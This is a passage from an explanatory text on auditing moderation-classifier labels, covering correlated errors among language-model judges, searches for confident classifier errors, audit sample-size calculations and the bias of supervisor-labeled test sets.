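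### Other models as a second opinion

Checking labels with another model is cheaper than using a panel of experts, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's. *Next Generation Active Learning* tests five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as annotators. The table compares the best of the five with a vote among them and with a combiner that learned how to weigh their answers from 50 correctly labeled cases.

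| Dataset | Best single model | Vote of five | Trained combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Types of question | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Medical abstracts | 73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

Voting was worse than the best single model on every dataset, though a site would need correct labels to know which model was best. The combiner also used confident pseudo-labels, but it beat both alternatives even without them, so the correct labels seem to account for most of its advantage. Besides these 50 cases, the researchers drew further outside evidence from a separate labeled validation set, which had almost 30,000 cases for the medical abstracts.

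Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

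*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training seed still shared some errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, such as an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

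Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The paper's similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, and they score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

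Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity matters when one model trains another, using 12 pairs of a small supervisor and a larger student on 15 tasks. On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, and training on their labels raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's, and this correlation weakened but remained after correcting for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that it is causal. Still, it suggests that a site choosing a second model should consider both its accuracy and how its mistakes compare with the first model's on some cases with known answers.

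### Searching for confident errors

A site can look for comments that its classifier confidently gets wrong, instead of asking for a second opinion on every case. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find web pages that would fool classifiers for hate speech and adult content. Workers earned a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, with more for errors that the classifier made confidently. Trusted judges decided whether the classifier was wrong about a page.

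The task took several attempts to design. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier had mislabeled them. Attenberg and colleagues solved these problems by creating a separate task for each kind of error.

For hate speech, the classifier was wrong about 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. The errors also had enough in common for a new classifier to learn them.

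These percentages measure how well people search, not how often the classifier is wrong in use. The method also depends on who judges the submissions. If the news site's own moderators did, a worker who found the local insult would earn no bonus, and the blind spot would stay hidden.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method takes the cases that a classifier labels confidently and groups those with similar features and confidence scores. A bandit algorithm then chooses a group and requests the true label of a random case from it. If it finds errors, it returns to that group more often. Checking a case removes it from the group, so the algorithm gives less weight to old results as the group shrinks.

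In one test, the classifier had trained only on black dogs and non-black cats, so it mistook white and brown dogs for cats. The bandit algorithm soon focused on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and checked white cats less often. It found errors more efficiently than random sampling or checking the least certain of these predictions.

The search works only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. It also needs true labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could supply them, with repeated labels to reduce noise. But if the workers make the same mistakes as the supervisor in some region, the search will find no errors there and sample elsewhere.

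### How many cases to audit

A random audit needs no theory about where the errors are. Suppose 2% of comments contain the local insult and the moderators mislabel half of them, so that 1% of all comments carry this error. An independent panel checks *n* comments chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the error is 0.99*ⁿ*, and the site wants this to be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

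The panel has to check 299 comments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of the error. For rare errors, the number of cases to check for that chance is about 3 divided by the error's share of all cases.

| Share of all cases with the error | Cases to check for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Attenberg and colleagues give an example of a rare error. If 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, it misses one page in every 20,000. An audit would need about 60,000 pages for a 95% chance of including a missed page.

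One example may not be enough to reveal a pattern. If the moderators also make random slips on 5% of comments, an audit of 299 will include about 15 slips, and a single error involving the insult could look like another one. A 95% chance of seeing at least three errors involving the insult requires 628 comments. Once someone suspects the insult, though, far fewer comments need checking. If half the comments that contain it have wrong labels, checking five of them gives a 97% chance of finding an error.

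The calculation also assumes that the panel recognizes every error. If its members miss the insult 80% of the time, they need to check about 1,500 comments instead of 299. If they share the blind spot completely, they won't find the error however many comments they check.

### Who labels the test set

A test set has the same weakness if its labels come from the supervisor. The difference between a classifier's measured and true accuracy is

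P(classifier and test label are both wrong in the same way) − P(classifier is right and test label is wrong)

In the earlier example, moderators always pass the local insult, which appears in 2% of comments. On their labels, classifier A, which errs only by passing the insult, scores higher than classifier B, which makes no mistakes. If the moderators also make random slips on another 3% of comments, A scores 97% and B 95%. The slips lower both scores equally, so they don't change the ranking.

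Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one language model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the scores against correct answers, separately for each pair of grader and model.

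To choose between A and B, the site needs independent labels only for the comments on which the two classifiers differ, because on all the others they are both right or both wrong. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about 20 on which they differ, all with the insult, and a panel that recognizes the insult could label them in a few minutes. Those labels would show that B is better. To find mistakes that both classifiers make, the panel would also have to check some comments on which the classifiers agree.
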